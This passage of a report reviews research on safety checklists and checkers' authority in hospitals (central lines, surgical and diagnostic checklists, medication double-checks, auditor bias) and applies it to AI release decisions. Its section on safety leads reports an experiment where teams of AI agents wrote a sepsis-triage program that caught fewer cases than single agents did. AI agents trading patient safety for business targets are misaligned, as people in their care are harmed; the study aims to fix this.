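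*Effectiveness of enhanced check during acute phase to reduce central venous catheters-associated bloodstream infections* (Lv, Huang and colleagues, 2022) reports on six intensive care units at a hospital in Sichuan, China, that increased how many insertions had a checker. In 2019 and 2020, infection-control staff with the authority to stop a procedure completed an insertion checklist only once a week. In 2021, nurses checked every insertion. If a doctor would not correct a violation, the nurse was to page the infection-control staff, who held the authority to stop the procedure.

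Infections fell from 10.24 to 6.33 per 1,000 catheter-days between groups of patients matched on age, illness and other characteristics. This is consistent with the idea that a checker with backing prevents infections mainly by being present. But the hospital also began checking, on the first, fourth and seventh days after insertion, how nurses looked after the lines, and either change could have caused the improvement. The two groups were also treated in different years, and there were no control units.

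A checker may not have to watch every insertion. In *Impact of two bundles on central catheter-related bloodstream infection* (Padilla Fortunatti, 2017), supervisors in a Chilean unit watched about half of the insertions. The unit's infection rate was 1.52 per 1,000 catheter-days, compared with 3.48 in the control group. However, the control group was not equivalent, and the unit had also introduced a bundle for maintaining lines.

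None of these studies compares units where the checker can stop the doctor with units that use the same checklist but where the checker can only record, so it is unknown how much difference the power to stop the doctor makes. A trial of this would be feasible, since hospitals have already let researchers randomise the whole package.

### The surgical checklist

Hospitals have used another checklist on far more patients, often without a strong checker. In 2008 the World Health Organization (WHO) introduced a 19-item surgical safety checklist, which the operating team goes through before the anaesthetic, before the first cut, and at the end of the operation. In a 2009 study of eight hospitals, in cities from Seattle to New Delhi, deaths and complications fell sharply after the hospitals introduced the checklist. Hospitals around the world then adopted it.

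From July 2010, Ontario's government required hospitals to publish how often they used a surgical checklist. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared three months before each hospital adopted its checklist with three months afterwards. A coordinator, often a nurse, typically determined whether the team had completed the checklist. Urbach and colleagues do not mention the coordinator having the power to halt an operation.

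*Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, 2015) reports a randomised trial at two Norwegian hospitals. Five surgical specialties adopted the checklist one after another in random order, and those still waiting served as controls. The English study used a similar design, but its order was not random.

| Study | Operations | Patients with complications | Deaths |
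|---|---|---|---|
| Eight hospitals, 2009 | Before and after | 11.0% to 7.0% | 1.5% to 0.8% |
| Urbach and colleagues, 101 hospitals | 109,341 before, 106,370 after | 3.86% to 3.82% | 0.71% to 0.65% |
| Haugen and colleagues, two hospitals | 2,212 without the list, 2,263 with all of it | 19.9% to 11.5% | 1.6% to 1.0% |

Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant, nor was the fall in deaths in Norway. Complication rates cannot be compared between studies because the researchers defined and counted complications differently.

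A lack of data is unlikely to explain Ontario's result. The confidence interval runs from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase, which is consistent with a modest benefit but not with a halving. Low-risk patients explain only part of the difference from the eight-hospital study. About 61% of the Ontario operations did not involve a hospital stay, which left little room for improvement. But among patients who did stay in hospital, deaths fell from 1.71% to 1.58%, a much smaller drop than in the eight-hospital study, where the starting rate was similar.

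Poor use of the list may explain more. Ontario's hospitals reported using it in at least 98% of operations after June 2010. In an editorial covered by The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*, the patient-safety researcher Lucian Leape doubted such figures. Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed the checklist in only 39% of operations after it became mandatory. Deaths there fell only among patients whose list was complete. That difference may not be due to the list, because teams are more likely to skip items in an emergency, when patients are also more likely to die. In a 2026 audit of a neurosurgical centre in Nepal, *Compliance and completeness of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist*, staff had not filled in the form for 38% of emergency operations.

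Preparation may matter too. Ontario did not require formal team training, and Urbach and colleagues observe that most other studies with large effects had combined the checklist with extensive training or with further checklists covering the whole hospital stay. Canadian supporters of the checklist, some of whom had helped to introduce it, objected to the study's methods and conclusions in an article published by Longwoods. They feared that publishing the study would harm patients.

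Alternatively, the early results may have overstated the benefit. Urbach and colleagues noted that people often work more carefully when they know researchers are watching, and that hospitals with favourable results are more likely to publish them. They also wrote that nobody had yet shown a benefit in a randomised trial, which Haugen and colleagues then did.

The Norwegian trial also has weaknesses. The 11.5% in the table leaves out 820 operations in which the team used only part of the checklist or none of it. This undermines the randomisation, since those operations may have been riskier. With all 3,083 operations included, complications still fell by 7.5 percentage points, compared with 8.4 in the main result, so the exclusion did not create the effect. More seriously, the trial randomised the order of only five specialties. The share of orthopaedic operations rose from 33% to 55% between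 the two stages. Haugen and colleagues adjusted for specialty and for the passage of time, but with so few groups, the results are more uncertain than their confidence intervals suggest.

Norwegian staff recorded whether the team had used each of the checklist's three parts, and all three were complete in only 73% of operations. Ontario's hospitals reported nearly perfect use but showed no clear improvement. A high completion rate is therefore poor evidence that a checklist is working, particularly when an organisation must publish the rate and its own employees report it. If an AI developer reported completing 100% of its release checklist, that would be similarly weak evidence unless someone had watched the steps and recorded the ones that staff missed.

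## Fieldwork on when nurses can stop doctors

Finding out whether nurses stop doctors, and whether the doctors listen, requires watching staff at work or asking them. Researchers did both in 19 English intensive care units. Nobody did so in Michigan while the programme was running, so the fullest explanation of its success is one its leaders helped write afterwards.

### Six explanations for Michigan

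Dixon-Woods, Bosk and colleagues (2011), in *Explaining Michigan*, tried to work out why the programme had succeeded. Two of the five authors, Christine Goeschel and Peter Pronovost, had run it. The other three are social scientists, who interviewed the two leaders, challenged their account and reinterpreted it with ideas from sociology. Together they arrived at six explanations:

1. Units joined because other units were joining. Forty signed up at first, and staying out became harder to justify as word spread.
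2. Conference calls and residential workshops, some with 500 people, created a community whose members cared what the others thought of them.
3. The leaders persuaded staff that line infections were avoidable harm and not a normal part of intensive care. They used infection figures and the story of Josie King, an 18-month-old who died after a series of hospital errors that began with a catheter infection.
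4. The checklist and the other measures changed habits and roles at the bedside.
5. Infection data put pressure on the units.
6. The leaders sometimes used threats and sanctions, which the paper calls "hard edges".

The authors had no observations from the units to test these ideas against, and they present them as hypotheses. Goeschel and Pronovost may also have seen the effects of their own leadership more easily than those of, say, a better supply of antiseptic.

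### The nurse's new role

Doctors normally monitor themselves, and a nurse who corrects one in the middle of a procedure can seem rude. *Explaining Michigan* argues that the checklist changed this by making the correction part of the nurse's job. Many people handle a central line over its lifetime, so staff can rarely trace an infection to one person's carelessness, and each person has less reason to be careful. The completed form also made each doctor's conduct visible.

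Strong evidence for the five precautions also protected the nurses, because a nurse could cite the research instead of relying on her own standing. Sara Cosgrove says in the Relias Media article that doctors at Johns Hopkins get very upset if someone who cannot cite published evidence tells them to change their practice.

At first, some doctors complained that the new arrangement might make them look stupid in front of colleagues, and some nurses expected doctors to react angrily. The programme's leaders encouraged senior doctors to ask nurses to challenge them, and told everyone that interruptions were justified because they protected the patient. Each unit could write its own version of the checklist as long as it kept the main principles, since people accept strict rules more readily when they have some say in them.

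### Data and threats

Each Michigan hospital received regular reports comparing its infection rate with those of the other participants, whose names the programme withheld. The leaders did not publish the rates, because they wanted to keep the teams' trust. Many units put their own figures on staff noticeboards or displayed the number of weeks without an infection. According to Dixon-Woods and colleagues, the comparisons first weakened the belief that there was no problem and then made teams want to keep up with the falling average. Staff could also see their own rate fall as they changed their practice, which encouraged them to continue.

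The leaders were less gentle with units that did not send in their data. They contacted the hospital's chief executive and, if the data still did not arrive, asked the unit to withdraw from the programme, though no unit withdrew.

They also let nurses phone the programme team, outside the hospital, if they could not stop a doctor from going ahead with an improper insertion. No nurse ever phoned, but on the conference calls some nurses said they had threatened to, and that the threat had worked well. Several doctors did phone, to complain that the programme was fomenting revolution among the nurses. The leaders explained that they wanted patients to get the best care, and the callers seemed to accept this.

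If these accounts are accurate, an escalation route can work without anyone using it, provided that doctors expect the person the nurse would contact to side with the nurse. But nurses told these stories on a call with many other hospitals, and those who had watched a doctor skip a step and kept quiet were probably less likely to volunteer.

*Incident reporting systems* quotes a much less encouraging account from Pronovost himself. He had asked nurses in the participating hospitals whether a new nurse would speak up if a senior physician ignored the checklist, and they almost always said there was no way she would. Their answers suggest that although all nurses were given the authority to stop doctors, some had much more of it in practice than others. The answers do not mean that Michigan's nurses never stopped anyone, because he had asked about the least secure checker facing the most secure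 doctor.

### Nineteen English units

Dixon-Woods and colleagues studied a similar English programme, Matching Michigan, while it was under way. For *Explaining Matching Michigan*, they spent about 910 hours observing 19 intensive care units, 17 of which had joined the programme, and interviewed 98 members of staff. Julian Bion, a co-author, had been the programme's senior clinical lead, but he did not see the raw fieldwork data while the programme was running.

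Staff in only eight of the 17 participating units understood that somebody should go through the checklist during the insertion, rather than use it afterwards as a form for auditing the procedure. Only two units were fully consistent in using it during insertions. Most of the 17 units therefore did not have the check that Michigan's leaders describe.

Hygiene was still mostly very good. Staff routinely cleaned patients' skin with chlorhexidine and consistently washed their hands, and most units used full drapes. Many had adopted these habits before the programme began, so a bedside checker is not the only way to get doctors to follow the precautions.

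The researchers sorted the 17 units by how much credit staff gave the programme. Staff in 11 units gave it little or none. Staff in five said it had strengthened work already under way. The researchers described the remaining unit as "transformed".

Earlier attempts to improve that unit had largely failed. When its staff began to collect infection data for the programme, they found a high rate that nobody had known about. A young consultant (in England, a fully qualified senior doctor) led the response. At first he and his colleagues chose only senior nurses as observers, because senior nurses would feel more confident about interrupting. The consultants also had nurses observe them when they inserted lines themselves, so that the junior doctors could see that the same rules applied to everyone. The unit's infections fell to zero.

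This is the clearest example in the fieldwork of a check that worked as its designers intended, but it comes from only one unit. The researchers could not verify the unit's infection rates, and regression to the mean may explain part of their fall.

### Authority that depends on senior doctors

Junior doctors performed most of the insertions in England, as they did at Johns Hopkins. Nurses could be very direct with them if the senior doctors approved. One nurse told Dixon-Woods and colleagues that nurses could order junior doctors to put on a gown and mask because the order came as much from the lead consultant as from the nurses. Another said it was hard when one consultant was enthusiastic about the programme and the other six thought it was rubbish.

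The same dependence undermines the precautions when a consultant ignores them. One junior doctor had inserted central lines wearing gloves but no other protective clothing, because the consultant in charge did it that way and would not allow anything else. Refusing would have made the rest of the day miserable. A nurse who stopped that junior doctor would in effect have been challenging the consultant.

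In *A qualitative study of speaking out about patient safety concerns*, Tarrant, Leslie and colleagues (2017) used the same visits and interviews to study how staff correct one another. Most corrections were small and effective. For example, when a junior doctor was about to inject a drug without disinfecting the connector, a nurse offered to fetch a wipe. Staff often made their corrections as jokes, and often spoke sharply if a patient was in immediate danger. Long-serving senior nurses had considerable influence over junior doctors, while newer nurses had much less.

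Senior doctors could easily refuse polite offers. In one unit, a junior doctor was struggling to insert a line in a patient's neck, and the consultant came over to look without putting on a gown. The nurse held out a gown pack and asked whether he wanted it. He said no several times. She told him she would leave it on the edge of the trolley in case he changed his mind, but he never put it on.

That nurse had followed what is now standard advice. In AHRQ's *How To Empower Staff To Speak Up*, an interview for hospital staff, the intensive care doctor Anne Donovan recommends that nurses describe what they saw without accusing anyone and offer a replacement, such as a new pair of gloves. If the doctor resists, the nurse should explain why sterile technique matters and ask for a pause. This is sensible when the doctor has made a slip and would welcome the correction. The consultant knew he had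 no gown on, so better wording would probably not have changed his mind. The nurse needed either the authority to stop the procedure or someone to call.

Another nurse did call somebody, the medical director, after repeated reminders had failed to make one doctor wash his hands. The next day, she said, the doctor practically stripped off and showered when he came in. A senior nurse in a different unit found that visiting surgeons ignored a private word, so she shamed them in front of their trainees. She told them that they could do what they liked on their own wards, but on her unit they would follow its rules. Both methods worked, by the nurses' own accounts, but a newly qualified nurse can't count on either, because one relied on a person who outranked the doctor and the other on the nurse's seniority in her own unit.

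Correction by colleagues also enforces what the powerful members of a group believe, whether or not they are right. When one junior doctor asked for a surgical cap before inserting a line, as good practice required, two consultants made fun of him, and one told the other to send him off for his "lucky hat". The programme had only recently added hats and masks to the English checklist, and many consultants doubted that they did any good. A nurse can see whether a doctor is wearing a cap, but is in a much weaker position to insist on one if the senior doctors reject the rule.

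A checker from outside the unit faces these pressures too. An infection-control nurse collecting data on one unit noticed two doctors wearing watches, against the rules. She told the researcher that she would not mention it, because she needed the staff to welcome her and act on her data. Tarrant and colleagues found that infection-control staff from outside the units felt this conflict most strongly. They did not report to the doctors they were checking, but they needed the doctors' cooperation, and that can be enough to keep a checker quiet.

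### Which lapses nurses mention

Central-line checks are simple by hospital standards, because a nurse can usually be certain that a doctor has skipped a step. For *What counts as a voiceable concern in decisions about speaking out*, Dixon-Woods, Aveling and colleagues (2022) interviewed 165 volunteers at three hospitals in two countries about how they decide whether to raise a problem. They found that certainty mattered a great deal. One member of staff watched a doctor insert a chest drain in a patient who seemed to be in excruciating pain. The staff member suspected that the doctor was doing it wrong but had never inserted one, and said nothing.

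The interviews also suggest that people find it easier to report a faulty computer system than a colleague's behaviour, and that they make allowances for someone who is tired or still learning. They may stop noticing a bad practice once it has become normal in their unit. These tendencies make it harder for a nurse to stop a doctor inserting a central line, because the nurse has to object to one person's conduct, usually a tired trainee's, and perhaps over something everybody in the unit does.

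Checklist items that call for judgement are harder still for nurses to enforce. Nurses can be a strong check on whether a doctor wears gloves and still have little influence over whether the procedure happens. Tarrant and colleagues describe a nurse who doubted that a patient needed a central line, because he was receiving so little of the drug it was for. She raised this with the junior doctor beforehand, but the doctor ignored her and went ahead, and the insertion was difficult and failed.

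Even a nurse who is certain of a lapse may not mention it if it seems minor. *Silence That Can Be Dangerous* asked doctors and nurses in cancer care how likely they would be to speak up in a series of imagined situations. Between 45% and 96% would do so, depending on the situation. On average they were least likely to mention a missed hand disinfection, and staff lower in the hierarchy expected to feel more uncomfortable about speaking up. Hand cleaning was also the step that doctors at Johns Hopkins missed most often, so a check that relies on nurses choosing to speak up could be weakest where doctors need it most. A checklist item for hand washing partly solves this, because the nurse has to record whether the doctor did it.

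The immediate situation also matters. Szymczak (2016), in *Infections and interaction rituals in the organisation*, interviewed 103 clinicians at an American hospital about breaches of infection control. Their decisions about speaking up depended on whether the people involved were focused on the same thing, how the encounter had gone so far, and whether others were watching. A formal check helps with at least the first of these, since the doctor and nurse both know that the nurse is there to observe the insertion. Donovan recommends a pause before every insertion because the nurse will find it easier to speak again once the two have spoken.

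Hospitals cannot easily learn from a questionnaire whether nurses speak up. According to *ICU nurses handle medical errors differently than they say they do*, a summary of research by Nancy Elder and colleagues, 55% of intensive care nurses at a group of hospitals said in a survey that they reported mistakes that had caused no harm. In focus groups, nurses from the same hospitals said they often did not. They raised doctors' errors only indirectly, for example by asking what the doctor had meant to order. All the hospitals had taken part in teamwork training to reduce infections, but who had power over whom still largely determined how people dealt with errors.

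More recent interviews suggest that the problem persists. In *Exploring Barriers and Facilitators* (2026), intensive care and infection-control staff at two Saudi hospitals said that doctors' dominance and nurses' hesitation made it harder to prevent infections from urinary catheters. In *‘More than Just a Personal Assistant’* (2026), Australian nurses who assist anaesthetists described adapting to the doctors' preferences and moods instead of challenging them.

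### Who counts the infections

Michigan relied on independent infection-control staff, but the English programme let each unit decide how to collect and report its data, using common definitions and guidance. *What counts?* (Dixon-Woods, 2013) explains that in practice the unit's own doctors typically decided whether an infection counted.

The rules for counting infections left plenty of room for interpretation. Under the stricter of two definitions, a laboratory had to find the same organism in a blood sample from the line and another from elsewhere in the body. Many English laboratories were not equipped for this, so most reported infections met only the looser definition, which required one sample and a doctor's judgement about where the infection had come from. Units also disagreed about which patients to include. Some left out people who had a line for only a few hours after heart surgery,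 and others left out those with several lines after complex operations.

Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues (2012) found little sign in 17 of the units that doctors were hiding infections. They describe the variation in the figures as "largely artless rather than artful". Staff who wanted to report honestly still produced figures that could not be compared, because they tested different patients and classified the results differently.

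Independent counting is useful even when nobody is cheating. In the English units where the programme had least effect, some staff dismissed a high infection rate as bad data. Others took a low rate as proof that they had nothing to improve, although their data were not always good enough to support that. Staff who distrust the count, or trust it too easily, have little reason to change. Only three of the 17 units displayed their infection rates where all staff could see them.

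The contrast does not prove that independent counting made Michigan's programme work, because the two programmes also differed in leadership, starting infection rates and how often participants met. Dixon-Woods and colleagues cite deaths, which are much harder to misclassify, as reassurance that Michigan's units did not simply underreport. *Explaining Matching Michigan* describes that evidence as mixed, because deaths in hospital fell more at 95 participating hospitals than at 364 others in the region, but the difference in deaths within 30 days was not statistically significant.

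### Nurses who did not see it as safety work

Elder, Brungs and Nagy (2008), in *Intensive care unit nurses' perceptions of safety*, studied units that had greatly reduced line infections with checklists, education and other measures. A year later, the nurses did not regard the programme as an example of improving patient safety, even though it had given them a part in preventing fatal infections. They also did not feel that their units had become safer overall.

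The researchers held eight focus groups with 33 nurses from four community hospitals. According to *Intensive care nurses tend to identify patient safety practices from self-initiated tasks*, a summary of the study, the nurses thought of safety as tasks they initiated themselves and whose results they could see, such as double-checking a drug or making sure a patient could not fall out of bed. A line infection may not appear until after the patient has left the hospital, and a nurse who prevents one never finds out.

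Infections had fallen anyway, so a programme can evidently succeed even if nurses don't think of it as safety work. But a checker who stops a doctor has to face an argument and never sees the infection she may have prevented, so she has little reason to put up with the unpleasantness. Michigan's noticeboards and counts of infection-free weeks may have helped by making the benefit visible. The nurses in Elder's study also did not connect the programme with management's interest in safety, which gave them little reason to be confident that managers would support them in a dispute.

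### Conditions for a working check

The table lists the conditions that this evidence supports. *Explaining Matching Michigan* and the paper by Tarrant and colleagues count as one study because they draw on the same fieldwork.

| Condition | Evidence | Does it rest on one study? |
|---|---|---|
| Senior doctors support nurses who stop junior doctors | Michigan leaders' account; English fieldwork | No |
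| Nurses can escalate to someone the doctor has to listen to | Michigan leaders' account; English fieldwork | No, but there are few cases |
| The item is observable, and senior doctors accept the evidence for it | Michigan leaders' account; English fieldwork; interviews at three hospitals | No |
| Senior doctors let nurses check them too | Michigan leaders' account; one English unit | No, but researchers studied only one such unit directly |
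| The first checkers are experienced nurses | One English unit | Yes |
| People outside the unit count the infections | Contrast between Michigan and England | No, but neither study tested it |
| Checkers can see what their work achieves | Focus groups at four American hospitals | Yes, and only by inference |

Of the conditions, senior support has the best evidence, but it is the hardest to reproduce at an AI developer because executives would have to back a checker who tries to stop their own launch.

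## Experiments on checklists, second checks and biased judgement

The fieldwork shows when nurses can make doctors complete a step that anyone in the room can see. An AI release also depends on items that require judgement, which a checker cannot settle just by watching. Experiments have tested whether checklists, second checks and having to justify a decision improve people's judgement. They usually test one kind of check at a time, which the hospital programmes never did. But in most of these experiments, nobody stood to gain from the wrong answer.

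### Checklists for diagnosis

Doctors often miss a diagnosis because they never thought of it or settled on another too early. Researchers have tried two kinds of checklist to prevent these errors. A specific list names the illnesses that could explain a symptom such as breathlessness. A general list applies to any patient and has prompts for doctors to pause, consider alternatives or watch for errors in their own thinking.

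Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues (2021), in *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially*, randomly assigned 90 medical students in Berlin to different methods of diagnosing six simulated patients, all of them short of breath. One group gave only a final diagnosis. A second group also wrote down every diagnosis they considered and ranked them, which is the main instruction on most general checklists. The remaining students did the same using a list of 17 possible diagnoses. The list included the correct diagnosis for half of the cases, and the researchers warned the students that it might be missing.

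| Method | Correct diagnoses | Average confidence (10 to 100) | Minutes per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final diagnosis only | 49% | 59 | 2:59 |
| Write down and rank | 53% | 65 | 3:28 |
| List with the right diagnosis | 75% | 73 | 3:52 |
| List without the right diagnosis | 43% | 68 | 4:20 |

After adjustment for case difficulty, a list with the right diagnosis raised accuracy by 23 percentage points (95% confidence interval 11 to 34). The general instruction raised it by 4 points and an incomplete list lowered it slightly, but both changes could easily be due to chance.

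The specific list seems to have helped the students' memory more than their judgement. Students who only wrote down and ranked their ideas included the right diagnosis in 69% of cases and chose it in 53%. When the printed list contained the right diagnosis, students included it in 89% of cases and chose it in 75%. Once they had included it, they were about as likely to choose a different diagnosis as students without the list.

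Students whose list lacked the right diagnosis scored about ten points higher on confidence than students without a list, although they were no more accurate. If an AI developer's release checklist left out the risk that mattered, completing it might reassure the executives in the same way.

Other experiments on specific lists have had mixed results. *Strategies to reduce diagnostic errors*, a systematic review, reports better accuracy in two Canadian cardiology studies and no difference from usual care in a study that used a list of symptoms. In *An Investigation of Diagnostic Accuracy and Confidence Associated with Diagnostic Checklists*, therapists who used checklists on written cases were more accurate and more confident, and diagnosed fewer disorders that the patient did not have. But the checklists could also lead them to miss more real disorders, and in a safety review, missing a real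 danger is usually the worse mistake.

The evidence for general checklists is weaker. Kämmer and colleagues note that earlier research had not shown that these checklists, or other general debiasing methods, substantially reduce errors. A training session may work better than an item on a checklist. PsyPost's *Rewiring decision making* describes an experiment on confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Graduate business students who had taken a training session on this bias made better decisions on a later business case, even though nothing in the case reminded them of the training. However, the students were not defending their own project, as a team that wants to release its model would be.

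### Second checks of medicines

Many hospitals require a second nurse to check certain medicines before the first nurse gives them. The check is independent if the second nurse works everything out without hearing the first nurse's answer. It is primed if the first nurse passes on information, such as the drug and dose, because the second nurse may then see what she expects.

Koyama and colleagues (2019), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, found only 13 studies that measured the effect of double-checking or how often nurses did it. They rated three as good quality, and only two of those compared error rates. One followed nurses in a Finnish hospital, where the odds of an error were 56% lower with a double-check. That study did not assign the checks at random, so the difference may have had other causes. None of the 13 studies measured harm to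 patients, and only three distinguished independent checks from primed ones.

The other good study was a simulation in which researchers planted errors for 43 pairs of nurses to find. With a double-check, 33% of pairs noticed a wrong dose, compared with 9% of those following the single-check rule. All of the double-checking pairs noticed a wrong drug, compared with 54% of the others. However, the dose result was not statistically significant, and the two groups handled different drugs. Koyama and colleagues add that in some pairs a junior nurse did not correct a senior one.

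In a larger study of double-checking in everyday use, observers shadowed 298 nurses at a children's hospital in Sydney in 2016 as they gave 5,140 doses. The hospital's rules required an independent check for 3,563 of these. The written policy barred nurses from sharing details of the medicine before the check and included a flow chart of each nurse's role.

Nurses did an independent check for 36 of the 3,563 doses, or 1%. They did a primed check for 92.5% and an incomplete check or none for the rest. An auditor who counted only whether a second nurse had taken part would have reported compliance of more than 93%. The error rate was 72 per 100 doses with a double-check and 71 without one, and adjustment for the nurses, patients and conditions did not reveal a clear benefit. (The count includes minor departures from hospital policy, which is partly why it is so high.)

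Where double-checking was optional, nurses did it for about a quarter of doses. Those doses had 29 errors per 100, compared with 37 per 100 for doses that weren't double-checked. Almost none of the optional checks were independent either, so a check that isn't independent may still help when a nurse asks for one because she is unsure. Alternatively, nurses who ask for a check may be more careful in general.

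Even a genuinely independent check may not improve error detection. *Is independent double-checking superior to single-checking in medication administration error detection* (2026), a randomised simulation trial, found that independent checks helped experienced nurses detect more errors but did not help nurses early in their careers. The checks added about five minutes to each set of medicines. The paper also warns of social loafing, in which each person performs worse because they are working in a pair.

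In *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) attribute skipped checks largely to working conditions: interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded medicine rooms and the lack of a second nurse. Nurses also skip checks they think unnecessary, so two nurses may both skip a check that was meant to stop one of them from cutting corners.

Some hospitals are reconsidering double-checks. *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, an article in Hospital + Healthcare by members of the Sydney research team, describes an American children's intensive care unit that stopped requiring them for high-risk medicines. Researchers followed 4,417 children over 40 months and found no increase in errors, deaths or length of stay. A British study listed in the ISRCTN trial registry, which received ethical approval in June 2026, will try reducing routine double-checks on hospital wards.

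The nurse at a central-line insertion has an easier task, because she can see whether the doctor is wearing a gown. But if she takes his word that he washed his hands before he came in, her check is primed too. A safety reviewer at an AI developer is primed in the same way by reading the testing team's summary before the results. Asking the reviewer to write down a conclusion from the raw results before reading the summary would make the check more independent, though the reviewer would need enough skill to reach one.

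### A checklist for reviewing big decisions

In *Before You Make That Big Decision* (2011), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his co-authors Lovallo and Sibony present a checklist for executives who have to accept or reject a proposal from their staff, a judgement closer to a release decision. They argue that people can't detect biases in their own thinking, even when they know such biases exist, but can often spot them in other people's. The reviewer answers the first three of the checklist's twelve questions privately, puts the next six to the team, and uses the last three to test the proposal.

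1. Could self-interest have led the team astray?
2. Has the team fallen in love with its proposal?
3. Did anyone on the team disagree, and did the others take the objection seriously?
4. Does the argument lean too heavily on one memorable success?
5. Did the team consider realistic alternatives?
6. What information would the team want if it had to decide again in a year, and can it get any of that now?
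7. Where did the numbers come from?
8. Is the team assuming that a person or company that succeeded elsewhere will succeed here?
9. Is the team too attached to past decisions?
10. Is the main forecast too optimistic?
11. Is the worst case bad enough?
12. Is the team too cautious?

To answer the eleventh question, a team can hold a "premortem", in which its members imagine that the project has already failed and explain why. Whether the team held one is an observable item, but most of the questions are judgement items. The last question could push an AI developer towards a riskier release.

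Kahneman and colleagues insist that the reviewer be "completely independent" of the team that made the proposal. An executive who picks the team's members for their known opinions, or reveals a preference early, has in effect joined the team. One warning sign is that the company has begun to carry out the decision before making it. By that standard, a chief executive who has announced a launch date is no longer an independent reviewer of the release.

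The arrangement also differs from the one at Johns Hopkins, where the nurse checked someone more powerful. Here the decision-maker reviews subordinates. An executive with this checklist might catch wishful reasoning in a product team, but the list gives the team no way to stop an executive who reasons wishfully. According to the article, permanent internal critics face a related problem because they lose "political capital quickly". Its recommendation is to rotate the role and bring in outsiders.

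In support, the article cites research by McKinsey, a consulting firm that two of the article's authors advised or worked for. *The case for behavioral strategy*, published in McKinsey Quarterly, reports that researchers asked managers about 1,048 major decisions and 17 practices, eight concerning analysis and nine concerning the process of deciding. Moving from the bottom quarter of companies to the top quarter on process was associated with a return on investment 6.9 percentage points higher.

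This is a correlation between managers' own reports, and it does not test the twelve questions. Managers whose investments paid off may also remember the process more favourably, since people tend to assume that a successful organisation did everything well, an error the eighth question is meant to catch. The article's other evidence is the stories of three executives, under false names, who avoided mistakes by using the checklist. There is therefore little evidence that the checklist reduces bias, but the argument for separating the reviewer from the team doesn't depend on this evidence.

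### Having to justify a decision

People who expect to explain themselves may think harder, so a checker may improve their thinking before finding any mistake. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the research in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) and concluded that accountability leads to more careful and self-critical thinking only under rather narrow conditions. Before forming an opinion, people need to learn that they will have to justify themselves, and they should not know what the audience thinks. The audience should be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care more about accuracy and sound reasoning than about a particular result.

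People who know what their audience thinks tend to move towards that view. In one of Tetlock's experiments, participants expected to discuss issues such as capital punishment with a liberal, a conservative or someone whose views they did not know. They shifted towards the other person's view when they knew it, but thought in more complex ways when they could not guess it. People who have already committed themselves to a decision tend to put their effort into defending it. Extra thought can also do harm, for example when people give weight to irrelevant details because they want to seem thorough.

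During a central-line insertion, the hospital wants the doctor to conform. He knows that the nurse expects clean hands and a full drape, and the patient benefits even if he complies only to satisfy her. Conformity is a problem when a checklist item calls for judgement. A safety reviewer who reports to a chief executive knows which answer would be welcome, and may come to find that answer more convincing. Someone who writes the safety case after the company has announced the launch has a further reason to defend the decision.

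### Auditors and their clients

Auditors check a company's accounts, but the company usually hires and pays them. Don Moore, Philip Tetlock, Lloyd Tanlu and Max Bazerman (2006) argue in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* that this arrangement biases auditors who are trying to be honest. In their view, deliberate corruption is the smaller part of the problem. Auditors gradually, and mostly without noticing, come to see ambiguous evidence as their clients do.

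Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman tested this by giving participants the same information about a fictional company that was up for sale. Some played the seller's auditor and others the buyer's. The seller's auditors valued the company more highly, but this could have been just loyalty to the client. The researchers therefore also asked for private estimates and rewarded participants for matching the judgement of impartial experts. These estimates still favoured the client, so the participants seem to have believed them.

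Playing an auditor for less than an hour cannot reproduce an auditor's career. Professional standards and the risk of lawsuits may restrain real auditors, but long relationships with clients may also sway them. Kahneman and colleagues write that physicians can sincerely believe their decisions are not for sale and still lean towards their own interests.

Courage and full authority to stop a release would not help a checker at an AI developer who shared the bias, because the checker must first conclude that something is wrong. Changing who pays the checker addresses the bias more directly, and a field experiment in India has tried this with auditors.

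### Safety leads in teams of AI agents

A recent experiment compared several ways of assigning responsibility for safety, using AI agents (AI models that carry out tasks on their own) rather than people. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned Than Individual Agents*, had found that teams of agents met business goals better than single agents but were less aligned, meaning less faithful to the values their developers intended. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for the cause of the lower alignment and for ways to correct it.

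In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but the researchers made sure no program could do both. Averaged over five models, a single agent's program caught 24 percentage points more of the sepsis cases than one written by a team of a manager and eight coders. In a second task, a news recommender had to balance page views against misinformation.

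The researchers tried requiring a reviewer's approval for each piece of work. The reviewer could be a dedicated agent, a fellow coder or the manager, and in some versions was told to look for safety problems in the whole system. None of these reviews reliably closed the gap. On the sepsis task, telling every coder to take responsibility for safety did not help either, nor did making coders escalate their concerns to the manager.

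Naming one coder as safety lead worked better. The lead was responsible for the safety of the finished system and could change anyone's files. The researchers also tried having the manager write a safety document for the whole team.

| Change to the team | Gain in safety score, sepsis | Gain in safety score, news |
|---|---|---|
| Safety lead | 26 points | 1.5 points |
| Safety document | 15 points | 5 points |
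| Both | 32 points | 8.5 points |
| Single agent instead of a team | 24 points | 12 points |

The lead's gain on the news task was not statistically significant, so only the combination was fairly reliable. On the sepsis task, Srinivasan and colleagues attribute about three-quarters of the lead's effect to agents testing the whole program, noticing the harm and trying to fix it. Without a lead, agents tended to keep to their own part of the work even when they saw a problem. In further tasks that involved writing consulting proposals, an ethics lead from outside the normal chain of command, with authority over the team, also improved the results of the one model with the clearest gap.

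Nurses who share a check may also leave the responsibility to each other, so the result is a reason to test a named safety lead in human teams. The result is only suggestive for people, because the agents had no careers to protect and no employer who would resent a delay. The safety lead could also rewrite the program, which goes beyond stop authority. All the agents were versions of Anthropic's Claude, and other models might behave differently.

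### Which failures each check reduces

Researchers have tested these checks against forgetting more often than against corner-cutting or motivated reasoning.

| Kind of check | Forgetting or not knowing | Cutting corners | Motivated reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific list | Reduces it if the right item is on the list | No direct test | No direct test |
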